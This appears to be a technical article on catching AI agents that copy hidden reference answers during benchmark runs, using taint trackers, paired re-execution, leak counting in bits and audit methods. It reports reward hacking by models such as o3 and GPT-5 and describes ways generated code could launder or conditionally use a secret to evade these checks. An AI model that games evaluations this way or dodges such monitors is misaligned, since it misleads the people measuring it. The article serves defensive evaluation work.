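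The same operation can belong to any of these categories. A program might compress the answer because it compresses all its temporary files, or because compression happens to remove the label. The tracker records the same event in both cases, so testers need other evidence:

- **Use in the task.** A conversion that the solution needs has an innocent explanation. One that the program later reverses without having used the result is more suspicious.
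- **Treatment of other data.** If the program handles all its files the same way, the step probably has a general purpose. A special step for `answer.txt` needs explaining.
- **Behavior after an alarm.** An agent that changes only the form of the data after the tracker blocks it may be trying to get past the check. It may also be fixing what it takes for an ordinary error.
- **The transcript.** An agent may write that it wants to avoid detection, or search the sandbox for the tracker's files. The absence of such remarks proves little.

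None of these signs establishes intent on its own, but testers can combine them. Testers also have to establish that the answer influenced the submission, for instance by rerunning the code with a different secret.

The cheating in METR's and NIST's accounts was fairly open. The model o3 returned the scorer's result unchanged, and GPT-5 printed a flag to standard output. Neither account mentions a taint tracker, so these cases are weak evidence of whether models would try to evade one, especially after training that penalized only detected copying.

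### Process labels and closed sinks

Labeling whole processes is the most direct defense against laundering inside a program. The kernel tracker doesn't track individual operations within a process, so the program can't exploit mistakes in tracking them.

The drawback is dependency explosion. Tracking individual bytes avoids it but slows the program considerably, according to *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications*. A byte-level tracker also has to ignore most branching decisions to stay precise, as Penumbra's 15 million inputs show.

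The next table compares the methods on five programs. The entries follow from the rules, assuming that the trackers lose no labels for other reasons.

| Program | Value labels without control flow | Value labels with control flow | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens `answer.txt` | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Counts the file's lines, discards the count, solves the problem | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
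| Submits `hint` after changing it in the branch | missed | alarm | alarm |
| Submits `hint` after skipping the branch | missed | missed without static analysis | alarm |
| Copies the answer | alarm | alarm | alarm |

Testers can use the process label to decide which submissions to hold, and the value labels to help decide which ones reviewers examine first. An unlabelled value from a process that has read the answer should stay on hold, because laundering produces that combination.

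Process labels still depend on the kernel tracker monitoring every channel through which data can leave the process. On Linux, a process that ends returns an exit status from 0 to 255 to its parent, which can carry eight bits of information. The cautious rule that passes a child's label to its parent covers this channel but adds more false labels.

A sink should also *fail closed*, which means it refuses an output unless the tracker can confirm that the policy allows it. If the tracker crashes or loses its records, a network sink should block the connection. A submission sink can hold the file for review, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because of a fault in the tracker.

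A refusal can leak information if the program's choice to send data depended on the secret. An outside observer learns at most a yes or no from one refusal, but a program allowed to keep trying can produce a series of them. For secrets such as ANSWER, it is therefore safer to end the run at the first refusal.

### Counting leaks in bits

A label shows that information may have reached a sink, but not how much. If all possible answers are equally likely, an output reveals

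bits revealed = log₂(possible answers before ÷ possible answers after)

There are 100,000 five-digit strings from 00000 to 99999, so the complete answer contains log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. The variable `hint` reveals far less:

| Value of `hint` | Answers still possible | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,999 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 45,001 | 1.15 |

The average is 0.99 bits. No yes-or-no result can reveal more than one bit on average.

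But an average can hide a serious leak. Smith argues in *On the foundations of quantitative information flow* that the standard measure doesn't bound the resulting threat, and proposes measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try.

Suppose one program writes the whole answer if it ends in 0 and otherwise writes "none". Another always writes which quarter of the range contains the answer. The second reveals slightly more on average, 2 bits compared with about 1.8, but someone with the first program's output can name the answer about one time in ten, compared with one time in 25,000 for the second. On Smith's measure, the first program leaks about 13.3 bits and the second leaks 2. Smith's measure suits an evaluation better because a benchmark counts correct answers, and the first program could cheat successfully on a tenth of the tasks.

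*Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) calculates an upper limit on how much secret information a program's execution leaks. It models the run as a network of pipes from the secret to the output. Each value is a pipe that can carry only so many bits, and the upper limit is the most bits that could flow through the whole network at once.

If the program writes `hint` on 100 lines of a log, a tracker with control-flow labelling finds 100 labelled values. All of them depend on the same comparison, which can carry at most one bit, so the limit for the whole run is one bit. The comparison is the network's *minimum cut*, the set of connections with the smallest total capacity that separates the secret from the output.

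For the four-line program that copies the answer, the limit could be as high as 40 bits because the file stores five eight-bit characters, although the answer contains only 16.6 bits. The overestimate is deliberate, and MIT CSAIL's *Quantitative information flow measurement* describes the results as a conservative estimate of what an adversary could transmit by choosing the secret freely.

McCamant and Ernst analyze a program's branches before the run to account for decisions, then measure the flow during the run. They tested the method on five real programs in C, C++ and Objective-C, three of them with more than 250,000 lines of code, and found a previously unknown bug that violated a security policy. The method can therefore handle large programs, but these tests don't show how tight its limits would be for Python code running inside an interpreter.

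The limit also applies only to the runs the tool monitored. The program that copies only answers ending in 0 would get a low limit when the answer is 48213 and a much higher one when it is 48210. McCamant and Ernst's method can reuse a minimum cut to check later runs of the same program with little overhead. This helps more with the grader, which stays the same between submissions, than with generated code, which is new each time.

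Testers can use these counts to decide how much the grader should release. If it reports whether each of 40 hidden tests passed, the results can carry up to 40 bits. If it reports only the number of passes, there are 41 possible results, which carry at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits. The total can grow with each scored attempt, so testers also have to limit how many attempts receive feedback.

Limits like these work best when the secret is much larger than the permitted output. An access token of 40 random hexadecimal characters contains 160 bits and can't fit into a five-digit submission. The reference answer fits exactly, because a correct submission contains the same five digits.

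## Running the code twice with different secrets

Running the program again with a different reference answer can distinguish a copied five-digit answer from a computed one, which a limit on bits can't do. If the submission changes when the reference answer does, it depends on the reference file, whatever route the data took.

*Paired re-execution* runs the same generated code twice, changing only one secret, and compares what reaches the sinks. It needs no labels, because one pair of runs with different outputs disproves noninterference. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove that interference is equivalent to the secret having a causal effect on the output when all other inputs stay fixed, so the test is a controlled experiment on the program.

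| Program | Submission with 48213 in the file | Submission with 59102 in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the answer | 48213 | 48213 |
| Counts the file's lines, then computes the answer | 48213 | 48213 |
| Copies the answer | 48213 | 59102 |
| Submits `hint` | 1 | 1 |

The test clears the program that only counted lines, though a process label would flag it. It can also expose indirect flows, which the taint tracker in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ignores because blocking them would be too restrictive. But the test misses the last row because both numbers are above 45000.

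Equal outputs don't prove that the output is independent of the secret, because the program might react to a value that nobody tried. Tschantz and colleagues prove that sound detection is impossible for an analyst who can only experiment on a system from outside, and they recommend statistical tests instead.

### Keeping everything else equal

The testers save the program along with the sandbox's files, the environment variables and the network replies it received. They rerun this saved program instead of having the model write it again, because a model given the same task twice may write two different programs. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defense against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, compares an agent's actions with those of a second "shadow" agent and needs a language model to judge whether they are similar enough. When the testers rerun the same program, they can compare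 the outputs byte by byte.

They then fix the clock and the random seeds, including Python's hash seed, which can affect the order in which a program iterates over a set. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) changed only this seed in a security benchmark for agents, and up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed. The benchmark stored its tool list in a Python set, so the seed determined the order in which the agent saw the tools. With the seed fixed, repeated runs on the same server were identical.

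The replacement secret should be wrong but plausible. If the testers replaced the answer with `xxxxx`, the four-line program would crash at `int`, and so would a legitimate program that checked whether each file contained a number. Another five-digit number avoids this and leaves the file's length unchanged. The testers also have to replace every copy of the answer, including copies in configuration files and later commits. Otherwise, a program that reads a copy they missed will give the same output both times.

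Finally, evaluators compare the submission, any return value, the network requests and the files left behind across runs. If the program received a score during the original run, they should replay that score, because they have already declassified it.

### How many replacements to try

If each replacement has probability p of changing the output, then n independent replacements expose the dependence with probability

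1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a program submits only whether the answer is odd or even. Replacing the answer with a random one has a one-half chance of changing that bit. Five random replacements all leave it unchanged with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, so comparing the original run with five replacement runs exposes the leak with probability 31/32, or about 97%. This takes six runs in total.

The next table applies the formula to a true answer of 48213 and replacements drawn at random from the other five-digit strings.

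| What the program submits | Chance that one replacement exposes it | Chance after five | Replacements needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Whether the answer is odd or even | 50% | 97% | 7 |
| `hint` | 45% | 95% | 8 |
| The answer if it ends in 0, otherwise "none" | 10% | 41% | 44 |

Larger leaks are easier to find because two long outputs rarely match by chance. The last program is harder to catch because it writes "none" for the true answer and for nine out of ten replacements. A program that changed its output for only one number could go undetected through thousands of reruns that never tried that number. The 97% therefore applies to a balanced one-bit dependence and is a poor guide to how often the test would catch code written to evade it.

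### TightLip, LDX and secure multi-execution

*TightLip* (Yumerefendi, Mickle and Cox, 2007) built paired execution into the Linux kernel to stop ordinary programs from accidentally sharing private files. When a process tries to read a sensitive file, the kernel creates a copy of the process, called a doppelganger. The original gets the real contents, while the copy gets a version with the private data removed. The kernel then runs both with the same clock readings, network data and signals, and compares their system calls.

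If both processes try to send the same data, the kernel sends it once. If the data differs, the kernel can block the transfer or send the doppelganger's version. In tests with three unmodified file servers, transfers usually took no more than 5% longer, and never more than 30%.

Those servers are a favorable case because they copy files without interpreting them. If the scrubbed data makes the doppelganger take a different branch, TightLip can no longer match the two processes and has to treat everything the original process changes afterwards as sensitive. Generated code may well branch on a file's contents, even if it only searches the file for a word.

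*LDX* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) keeps the comparison going after such a branch. It gives each run a counter that increases with every system call. In one example, the program calculates a regular employee's raise with two system calls and a manager's with up to four. LDX adds two to the counter on the shorter branch, so both runs have the same count when the branches meet. Whichever run gets there first waits for the other, and LDX can then compare what they send.

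For each of 12 programs, Kwon and colleagues made one input change that caused a leak and one that was harmless. LDX classified all 24 cases correctly, while TightLip reported a leak every time. In a separate test on 22 programs, LDX found 340 outputs or other checked points that depended on the chosen inputs, compared with 107 for the taint tracker Taintgrind and 68 for libdft. Much of the difference is due to indirect flows, which the two trackers don't follow, but libdft also handled some library calls incorrectly.

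LDX changes each input by one, which exposes any dependence where every change to the input changes the output. It would miss `hint`, which stays the same because 48214 is also above 45000. Kwon and colleagues consider such dependences too weak for an attacker to exploit. Testers who care about partial leaks should use random replacements instead.

LDX slowed programs by an average of 6.08% with each run on its own processor, whereas libdft made them roughly six times slower. The 6.08% excludes the second processor's work, and Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018) later described the doubled processor time and memory as a drawback. LDX also requires a program's source code and a particular compiler, so it can't run a Python script as it stands. Testers who only compare the final submissions don't need LDX's counters.

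*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes a way to prevent leaks by running a program once for each security level. The public run receives a default value in place of each secret, and only this run can write to public outputs. In a sandbox, the submission would come from a run that never had the reference answer. The four-line program would submit a wrong number, while a program that computes the answer itself would still submit 48213.

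Devriese and Piessens prove that, in a small deterministic language, no program can leak a secret under secure multi-execution, even through its timing. They also prove that the method doesn't change the results of noninterfering programs that finish. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), detecting every violation precisely is impossible, so methods that avoid false alarms silently change what the program does. To protect a reference answer, testers can put a false answer in the sandbox and run the program once, which gives much the same protection. Secure multi-execution is more useful for an access token, which the program needs for one service but must not send anywhere else.

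In JavaScript tests with two security levels, running the levels in parallel generally took 2% to 25% longer than a single normal run and used 50% to 100% more memory. Running them one after the other usually took at least twice as long as a normal run but used little extra memory.

### Misses and false alarms

Paired re-execution can't detect a leaked answer that is already written into the program. Suppose the agent displays `answer.txt`, and the model then writes a program containing only `write("submission.txt", "48213")`. Replacing the file doesn't change this program's output, however many values the testers try. They can also run the earlier display command in pairs, but this shows only that the model received the answer, not that it used it.

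To test whether the model used the answer file, evaluators have to rerun the whole agent with different versions of the file and allow for variation between runs. *AgentTell* (2026) describes this kind of test for browser agents. It runs every task with each candidate value as the secret, and also with no secret, because an agent may choose a matching value by chance.

The testers have to compare how often each answer appears in each condition, because counting how often two runs disagree can miss a difference. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of an outcome with a probability of 0.5 in one condition and 0.6 in another. Two runs from different conditions disagree half the time, but so do two runs from the first condition. Suppose the agent submits 59102 in all five runs where the file contains that number, and in none of the five runs where it contains 48213. If the file had no effect,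 randomly dividing the ten runs into two groups of five would produce this pattern one time in 252. This calculation is a permutation test, the method Tschantz and colleagues favor.

A program may also check whether the secret looks real. Suppose it makes a rough estimate of 48200 and uses the number in the file only if it is close. With 48213 it submits the copied answer, and with 59102 it submits its estimate, so the test still finds a difference. But if the program solves the problem properly when the number looks wrong, both runs produce 48213 and the test misses the copying in the first run.

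When the secret is an access token, testers can avoid two problems by using two working tokens with the same permissions. If both tokens are invented, the service rejects them, and a program that would have leaked a working token may do nothing in either run. If one is real and the other invented, a harmless program may fail to download its data in the run with the invented token and cause a false alarm.

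Ordinary nondeterminism causes false alarms too. Kwon and colleagues ran five multithreaded programs 100 times each. The number of outputs flagged as dependent stayed the same in three programs but varied in the other two, a video encoder that printed its processing speed and a download program that made new internet connections each time. Testers can measure this variation by running the program twice with the same secret, but if they then ignore every output that varies, they will miss a secret hidden in one of those outputs.

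Some actions can't be repeated safely, such as sending an email or using a single-use token. The second run can receive the recorded reply instead of performing the action again, but a different secret may lead to a request with no recorded reply. If that request goes to a forbidden destination, the testers can stop, because the difference already shows that the program's requests depend on the secret. Otherwise they need a test copy of the service, because returning an error could make a harmless program fail, and stopping early would leave the rest of the program untested. A rerun also comes too late to prevent the original run from sending a secret. To do that, the system has to hold each request until both runs reach it, as TightLip does.

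### What the comparison leaves out

If the submission changes when only the contents of `answer.txt` differ between runs, the file influenced the submission. The comparison doesn't show which line of code read the file or which temporary files and child processes carried the data. A taint label with a provenance graph can show that path.

If the testers replace several secrets at once and the output changes, they can't tell which secret affected it. Replacing them one at a time takes longer, since ten secrets with five replacements each require 51 runs, including the original. Single replacements can also miss a program that reads three copies of the answer and submits whichever number appears at least twice. Changing any one copy doesn't change the submission, so the testers also have to change all three together.

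Giving each copy its own false value can identify the source in a single run. Tschantz and colleagues describe the barium meal, an old method for finding leakers in which investigators give each suspect a different version of a document and see which one appears in the press. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) similarly puts different values on the correct route and the decoys to test whether agents call the right web services. In the sandbox, `answer.txt` could contain 59102 and a later commit 31877, so a submission of 31877 would point to the commit. This works only if the program leaves the value recognizable.

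Comparing runs is more useful when a program disguises the data. Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues apply this approach to phone apps that may hide the private information they send (*Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis*). An encrypted copy of the answer still changes when the answer changes, if the testers fix the random numbers used for encryption.

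Testers can use process labels to choose which programs to rerun, just as TightLip creates a doppelganger only when a process tries to read a sensitive file. If a program opened `answer.txt` but its submission stays the same when they replace the answer several times, they can release the submission, provided no earlier command showed the answer to the model. If the submission changes, they can use the provenance graph to find which processes and files to examine.

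## What tracking costs in time and memory

A paired test runs the generated code once more for each replacement secret. A tracker's overhead is harder to predict because it depends on what the code does. A value or machine-instruction tracker adds work to each operation on data, while a kernel tracker adds work only to system calls. A program that multiplies matrices for a minute may make very few system calls, so a kernel tracker would hardly slow it, but a machine-instruction tracker could make it take several minutes.

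### Work, memory, records and upkeep

Cui and colleagues list the steps their kernel tracker, Agent-Warden, takes for each event. Checking the event, looking up and updating the labels, and sending a record out of the kernel all delay the system call. Building the provenance graph doesn't delay the call, but it uses processor time that other tasks on the machine could have used. Cui and colleagues measured only the total overhead, so their data can't be used to determine which step adds the most.

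The amount of *shadow memory* a tracker needs depends on the size of its labels. For a one-gigabyte NumPy array, libdft's one-bit labels take up 125 megabytes, while DataFlowSanitizer needs another gigabyte because it uses a byte of shadow memory for each byte of data. Each origin in The Fuzzing Book's `ostr` takes at least eight bytes on a 64-bit machine, so a megabyte of plain text needs at least eight megabytes of origins. A tracker can set this memory aside in advance, which makes labels quick to find, or allocate it only when labelled data appears, which saves memory but slows lookup. Wei (2014) worked on the second approach for mobile devices in *LazyTainter*.

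A short task produces few event records. In two case studies by Bao and colleagues, AgentLoupe wrote 165 and 126 log entries, with five exchanges with the model in each case. The number grows with process and file activity, and compiling a large program can involve a lot of both. If each record took 200 bytes, a task with a million events would need 200 megabytes. Testers who want to trace alarms later also have to keep the provenance graphs for every run.

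Upkeep takes staff time rather than machine time, because testers have to adapt a modified interpreter to new releases and maintain the policy. Livshits writes that choosing the policy is often at least as hard as building the tracker, and mentions a tool with 27 sources, 77 sinks and 7 sanitizers. Writing the rules has since become cheaper. Zheng and colleagues had a language model translate 607 policies into ActPlane rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents each, and estimate that an engineer would have cost $11 per rule. Someone still has to check the results, because overly broad rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 false alarms in the team's main test.

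### Kernel trackers

The three kernel trackers for agents all added less than 10% to the running time:

| Tracker | Workload | Runs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden, x86-64 | Loop that starts processes and reads, writes and renames files | 90 | 0.2% or 1.1%, depending on where it stores labels |
| Agent-Warden, ARM | Same loop | 90 | 3.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Agent reads a code repository | 5 | 4.5% |
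| AgentLoupe | Agent writes and checks a program | 5 | 8.0% |
| AgentLoupe | Agent compiles a program | 5 | 7.7% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replay of 68 agent actions | 3 | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Build of the Linux kernel | 3 | 6.5% |
| ActPlane, 100 rules | Build of the Linux kernel | 3 | up to 8.4% |

Each percentage is a share of a different total, measured on a different machine, so the trackers shouldn't be ranked by these numbers. Agent-Warden's loop uses no model, while the AgentLoupe tasks include time spent waiting for a live model, which makes any given delay a smaller share of the total. The trackers also do different work. AgentLoupe captures the agent's system calls and its messages to its model, and ActPlane checks rules, though no rule fired in these tests.

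Some of the differences are also close in size to the random variation. Agent-Warden's 0.2% has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so a single round could easily be faster with the tracker on. AgentLoupe's 8.0% is eight seconds on a 100-second task. Zheng and colleagues put one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so an extra turn could account for the whole difference. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of turns varies and report only averages.

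The compilation task is the better guide to generated code because it involves few exchanges with the model. It took 22.97 seconds with label passing switched off and 24.78 seconds with it on. This increase of 1.8 seconds is the smallest of the three tasks (the other two increased by 4.7 and 4.9 seconds), but at 7.9% it is the largest relative to the length of the task. Bao and colleagues write that this task minimizes the overhead of label passing, which is true only of the absolute increase.

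Zheng and colleagues also timed individual system calls. With 100 rules loaded, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, or 23 times as long, but opening a thousand files adds only 13 milliseconds. Replacing a process's program with a new one took 317 microseconds instead of 248, so doing this a thousand times adds less than a tenth of a second. The delay becomes noticeable in jobs like a kernel build, which start programs and open files continuously.

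### Trackers inside the program

Conti and Russo give no timings for their Python library. The closest figures in Livshits's 2012 survey are for a Java tracker that modifies the string library. It increased running time by 2% to 14% on small tasks, which may not be representative. A Python library could slow operations on labelled strings more, since each wrapper is Python code around a fast compiled method. But ordinary strings still use the original methods, so a program that never reads a secret should run at nearly full speed.

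Modified interpreters also added fairly little overhead in the older studies. A PHP tracker added less than 10% overall, although one test that mostly checked database commands took 77% longer. With TaintDroid, loading an app took 3% longer and taking a picture took 29% longer, a delay of about half a second. Wei reports TaintDroid's overhead as 14%.

Overhead varies more for trackers that rewrite Java bytecode. Livshits reports 9% to 125% for one tracker, and less than 1% to 37% after static analysis removed unnecessary tracking code. The analysis took up to half an hour for an application of about 50,000 lines, which is worthwhile for a server that runs for months but not for generated code that runs once. *Phosphor* (2014) gives an average overhead of 53% on a standard set of Java programs, with 3% in the best case. Hough and Bell describe the time and memory overhead of its 2025 successor,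 Galette, as competitive with that of two existing trackers on twenty real programs, so Galette's main advance was in accuracy.

JavaScript engines compile frequently used code to machine code while the program runs, and a tracker that prevents this loses much of the engine's speed. *Information Flow Tracking Meets Just in Time Compilation*, from around 2013, describes an engine that tracks labels in the compiled code. It was more than twice as fast as earlier interpreter-based trackers but still 73% slower than engines without tracking. Shar, the 2026 tracker by Zhang and colleagues, also works with compiled code and took 1.85 times as long as plain Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. On the same tests, it was 22.7 times faster than NodeMedic-FINE, whose rewritten source code can't benefit from native and compiled execution.

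Trackers that work on machine instructions are the slowest, as the next table shows for Dytan and libdft. DataFlowSanitizer should be faster than either, but testers would have to time it on a copy of CPython rebuilt with it, because results from other C programs would predict its speed there poorly.

| Tracker | Year | Workload | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dytan | 2007 | gzip | about 30 times, or 50 with control-flow labelling |
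| TaintDroid | 2010 | Five phone tasks | 1.03 to 1.29 times |
| JavaScript engine with tracking in compiled code | around 2013 | Three benchmark suites | 1.73 times on average |
| Phosphor | 2014 | DaCapo, a set of Java programs | 1.53 times on average |
| libdft | 2016 | Programs in the LDX tests | about 6 times |
| Shar | 2026 | NodeMedic's JavaScript benchmarks | 1.85 times |

The figures in every row but the last are out of date, because processors, interpreters and phones have changed since then. None of the rows covers Python. CPython does more work for each simple operation than compiled JavaScript does, so label handling might add proportionally less overhead, but this needs measuring.

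Overhead also depends on how much data is labelled. Livshits warns that a policy with few sources can make a tracker look faster than it is, because it has little data to follow. In a sandbox, the reduction in overhead can be real. Most programs that don't cheat never touch `answer.txt`, so a tracker that does less work for unlabelled values will add the least overhead to those programs.

### A task of 100 seconds

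A twentyfold slowdown sounds prohibitive, but it applies only while the generated code is running. During the rest of the task, the agent is mostly waiting for its model, which the tracker doesn't slow down. If a task takes T seconds, the code runs for c of them, and the tracker makes the code s times slower, then

added share of the total time = (s − 1) × c ÷ T

Suppose a task takes 100 seconds and the code runs for 5. A twofold slowdown adds 5 seconds, or 5%. A twentyfold slowdown turns the 5 seconds into 100, so the task takes 195 seconds, or 95% longer. The next table compares this with a task of the same length in which the code runs for 80 seconds, for example because it trains a small model:

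| Slowdown of the code | Code runs for 5 of 100 seconds | Code runs for 80 of 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 times | +4% | +68% |
| 2 times | +5% | +80% |
| 6 times | +25% | +400% |
| 20 times | +95% | +1,520% |

In the last case, tracking lengthens a task from less than two minutes to 27 minutes. A machine-instruction tracker may therefore be practical for short math problems but not for machine-learning tasks, which spend most of their time running code.

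The load on the sandbox machine also rises by more than the percentages in the middle column. The model usually runs on other hardware, so at a twentyfold slowdown the sandbox's processor is busy for 100 seconds instead of 5. A machine that could serve twenty agents by running each one's code while the other models generate output can then serve only one or two.

### When the tracker changes the score

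Some tasks have a time limit or award points for speed, like the one that asked o3 to write a graphics routine. With a limit of ten seconds, a correct program that needs six will pass without tracking but fail under a tracker that doubles its running time. Even a kernel tracker that adds 3.5% can push a program from 9.8 seconds to over ten.

The slowdown varies from program to program, so raising the time limit in proportion doesn't solve this. If one submission takes 4 seconds and another takes 3, the second should win. But if the tracker slows the first twofold and the second sixfold, they take 8 and 18 seconds, and the first wins. Memory limits cause a similar problem, since shadow memory can make a legitimate program exceed the limit and crash.

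Because tracking slows code down, testers should run the submission twice, once without the tracker to measure its speed and once with the tracker and much more generous limits. They should do the same for the agent's own speed tests, because an agent that times its code under a tracker may choose the version the tracker slows least instead of the fastest one. If the whole task has a deadline, testers should count only the time the code would have taken without tracking.

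The tracked and timed runs can differ in behavior as well as duration. A program may search for better solutions for nine seconds and then submit the best one it has found. Under a tracker, it tries fewer candidates in that time and may submit a different one. Another program may try to solve the problem without copying and read `answer.txt` only when time is running out. If the tracker slows it down enough to trigger that read, the tracked run would show copying that never happened in the timed run.

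The testers can prevent much of this by *replay*, which means giving the second run the recorded inputs of the first, including its clock readings, as in a paired test. The program then stops searching after the same candidate, even if it runs more slowly. Programs with several threads remain difficult because the tracker can change the order in which the threads run. If the two runs produce different outputs, the testers can't use the labels from one to judge the other.

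### Tracking every run or only some

With replay, the testers also don't have to track every submission in detail. They can track a random sample, or run a low-overhead kernel tracker on everything and replay only the correct submissions from processes that read a secret. Replay doesn't call the model again, because the testers rerun the commands it already wrote.

Take 1,000 tasks of 100 seconds each, a value tracker with a twentyfold slowdown, and a kernel tracker that adds 5%. Suppose that 30 passes look suspicious. The extra machine time is then:

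| What the testers track | Code runs for 5 of 100 seconds | Code runs for 80 of 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Values in every run | 26 hours | 422 hours |
| Values in a random 5% of runs | 1.3 hours | 21 hours |
| Processes in every run, then values in a replay of the 30 suspicious passes | 2.2 hours | 15 hours |

A random sample can show that a model copies answers, but it can't correct the model's score. If 100 of the 1,000 submissions contain a copied answer, a 5% sample will almost certainly include at least one of them, but about 95 others will still count as passes. If only ten contain a copied answer, the sample misses all of them about 60% of the time.

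Replaying the suspicious passes is better for correcting scores, since a copied answer raises the score only if the submission passes. However, a pass won't look suspicious if the answer came from an unlisted file or through a channel the kernel tracker doesn't monitor. The testers can check for this by also replaying a small random sample of the other passes, with every file outside the permitted list labelled UNKNOWN. They must save the files and network replies from every run, because they don't know in advance which runs they will replay.

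Replay can't stop an access token from leaving the machine, so the network check has to be active in every run, including the timed ones. Testers can either keep a kernel tracker on, which adds a few percent to the running time, or cut off the network during timed runs and supply recorded replies.

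## What a labelled output proves about cheating

Suppose the tracker raises an alarm because a value labelled ANSWER has reached the submission file. The testers now know where some of the data came from, but they can't call the run cheating until they have shown that the program read the secret answer, that the answer influenced the submission, that the policy forbade that influence, and that the score depended on it.

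### Four steps from an alarm to a verdict

| Step | What a label contributes | What else the testers need |
|---|---|---|
| The program read the secret | Strong evidence, if the tracker adds the label only after a successful read | A record that generated code can't edit |
| The secret influenced the submission | From a process label, only that it could have; from a value label, a chain of copies and calculations | Reruns with a different secret |
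| The policy forbade the influence | The name of the source | The policy and the task's instructions |
| The score depended on it | Nothing | A grade for what the program submits without the secret |

Some evaluators fail a run for using a banned command, without checking whether its output helped the agent. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's history. If the evaluators can't disable these commands, they search the record of each run afterwards and mark a successful run as failed if it contains either one. The rule is easy to apply, but it also fails an agent that displayed only old commits and then fixed the bug itself.

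An attempt to reach a secret proves even less about cheating than a successful read does. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports an audit of an agent that writes formal proofs, which found 425 requests to public code-hosting sites across 26 of 86 tasks. The benchmark's files are public, but nobody established whether any of the requests would have returned reference material.

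*RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents recreate existing software, audits the first two steps separately. One audit checks for forbidden operations, such as network access or opening protected files. The other counts the lines of delivered code that exactly match the original. Agents sometimes attempted forbidden operations, but the matching lines never exceeded 3.2% of the original, and the median was below 0.1% on every platform. These low figures rule out large-scale verbatim copying, though an agent could have reworded what it read.

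Testers who have only a process label can often establish the first of these two steps but not the second. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) scores this situation as 1 on a scale from 0 for no leak to 3 for a leak that mattered. A 1 means that the agent could reach unintended content, but it is unclear whether the content was useful.

The third step depends on rules that people chose. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts hardcoding an answer found in a test file as reward hacking, but not reading the file. Under a stricter policy, the read alone would break the rules, even though the tracker would produce the same label under either policy.

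The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose a program computes 48213, opens `answer.txt` to check the result, and submits its own number. It broke the rules by using the file but would have earned the same score without it. Another program might copy the answer correctly and still fail because its submission is in the wrong format. Neither program's benchmark score needs correcting, though both cases matter to someone studying how the model behaves. Paired re-execution can test the second and fourth steps together if the testers also grade the rerun. If a program passes with the true answer in the file and fails with a false one, its pass depended on the file.

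### How often an alarm is correct

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few submissions contain copied answers. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 4,000 passing submissions, 200 (5%) contain a copied answer. A process-level alarm catches 95% of these (190) but also flags 20% of the honest submissions (760). A value-level alarm catches 80% of the copied answers (160) and flags 0.5% of the honest submissions (19).

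| | Process-level alarm | Value-level alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers caught | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 760 of 3,800 | 19 of 3,800 |
| Total alarms | 950 | 179 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 20% | 89% |
| Copied answers among submissions without an alarm | 10 of 3,050 (0.3%) | 40 of 3,821 (1.0%) |

The process-level alarm catches more copying, but four out of five of its alarms are for honest submissions. In most of those cases the program did open the file, so the alarm would be correct about that first step and wrong only as evidence of copying.

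In general, if a share r of submissions contain copied answers, and the alarm flags a share d of those and a share f of the honest ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = r × d ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

With the same two detectors, the result changes sharply with r:

| Submissions with a copied answer | Process-level alarms that are correct | Value-level alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
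| 1% | 5% | 62% |
| 5% | 20% | 89% |
| 20% | 54% | 98% |

Real models can differ this much. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models tasks that no honest solution could pass, and their cheating rates ranged from 1.7% to 21.7%. So the same alarm can be weak evidence against one model and fairly strong evidence against another.

The testers can also combine the two alarms. If every submission with a value-level alarm also has a process-level alarm, 179 submissions have both and 771 have only the process-level one. Of those 771, 30 (about 4%) are copied answers. The testers can't fail all 771 on that evidence, but they can rerun them with different secrets. Repeating the same tracking wouldn't help, because an honest program that set off the alarm by counting the lines in every file would set it off again.

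Some evaluators already follow a broad search with a stricter review. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an audit of 567 runs in which agents wrote programs for solving logic problems. One language model looked for signs of network access or borrowed solvers, and another then decided whether each flagged run had broken the rules. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first used a pattern matcher designed to miss few cases, then asked a language model whether each flagged agent had both found and used the reference solution.

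To estimate d and f for a real tracker, testers need submissions whose origin they already know. Ghosh's impossible tasks are designed so that only cheating can produce a pass. Testers could adapt this by putting the same false number, say 59102, in both `answer.txt` and the grader. A program that solved the problem correctly would fail, and one that passed would almost certainly have taken the number from the sandbox. Counting the alarms among those passes would estimate d. To estimate f, testers could run programs known not to cheat, including some that search folders or open many files.

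### Evidence from records, judges and the model itself

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* describes a method that works on records a benchmark has already saved. It uses four checks. One searches for the origin of each answer value, another reruns the grader on the saved output, a third compares the agent's claim of success with the regraded result, and the last repeats the task five times to test whether the score is stable. The researchers applied the checks to five agents on a benchmark of professional tasks. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 (22.6%) cleared all four.

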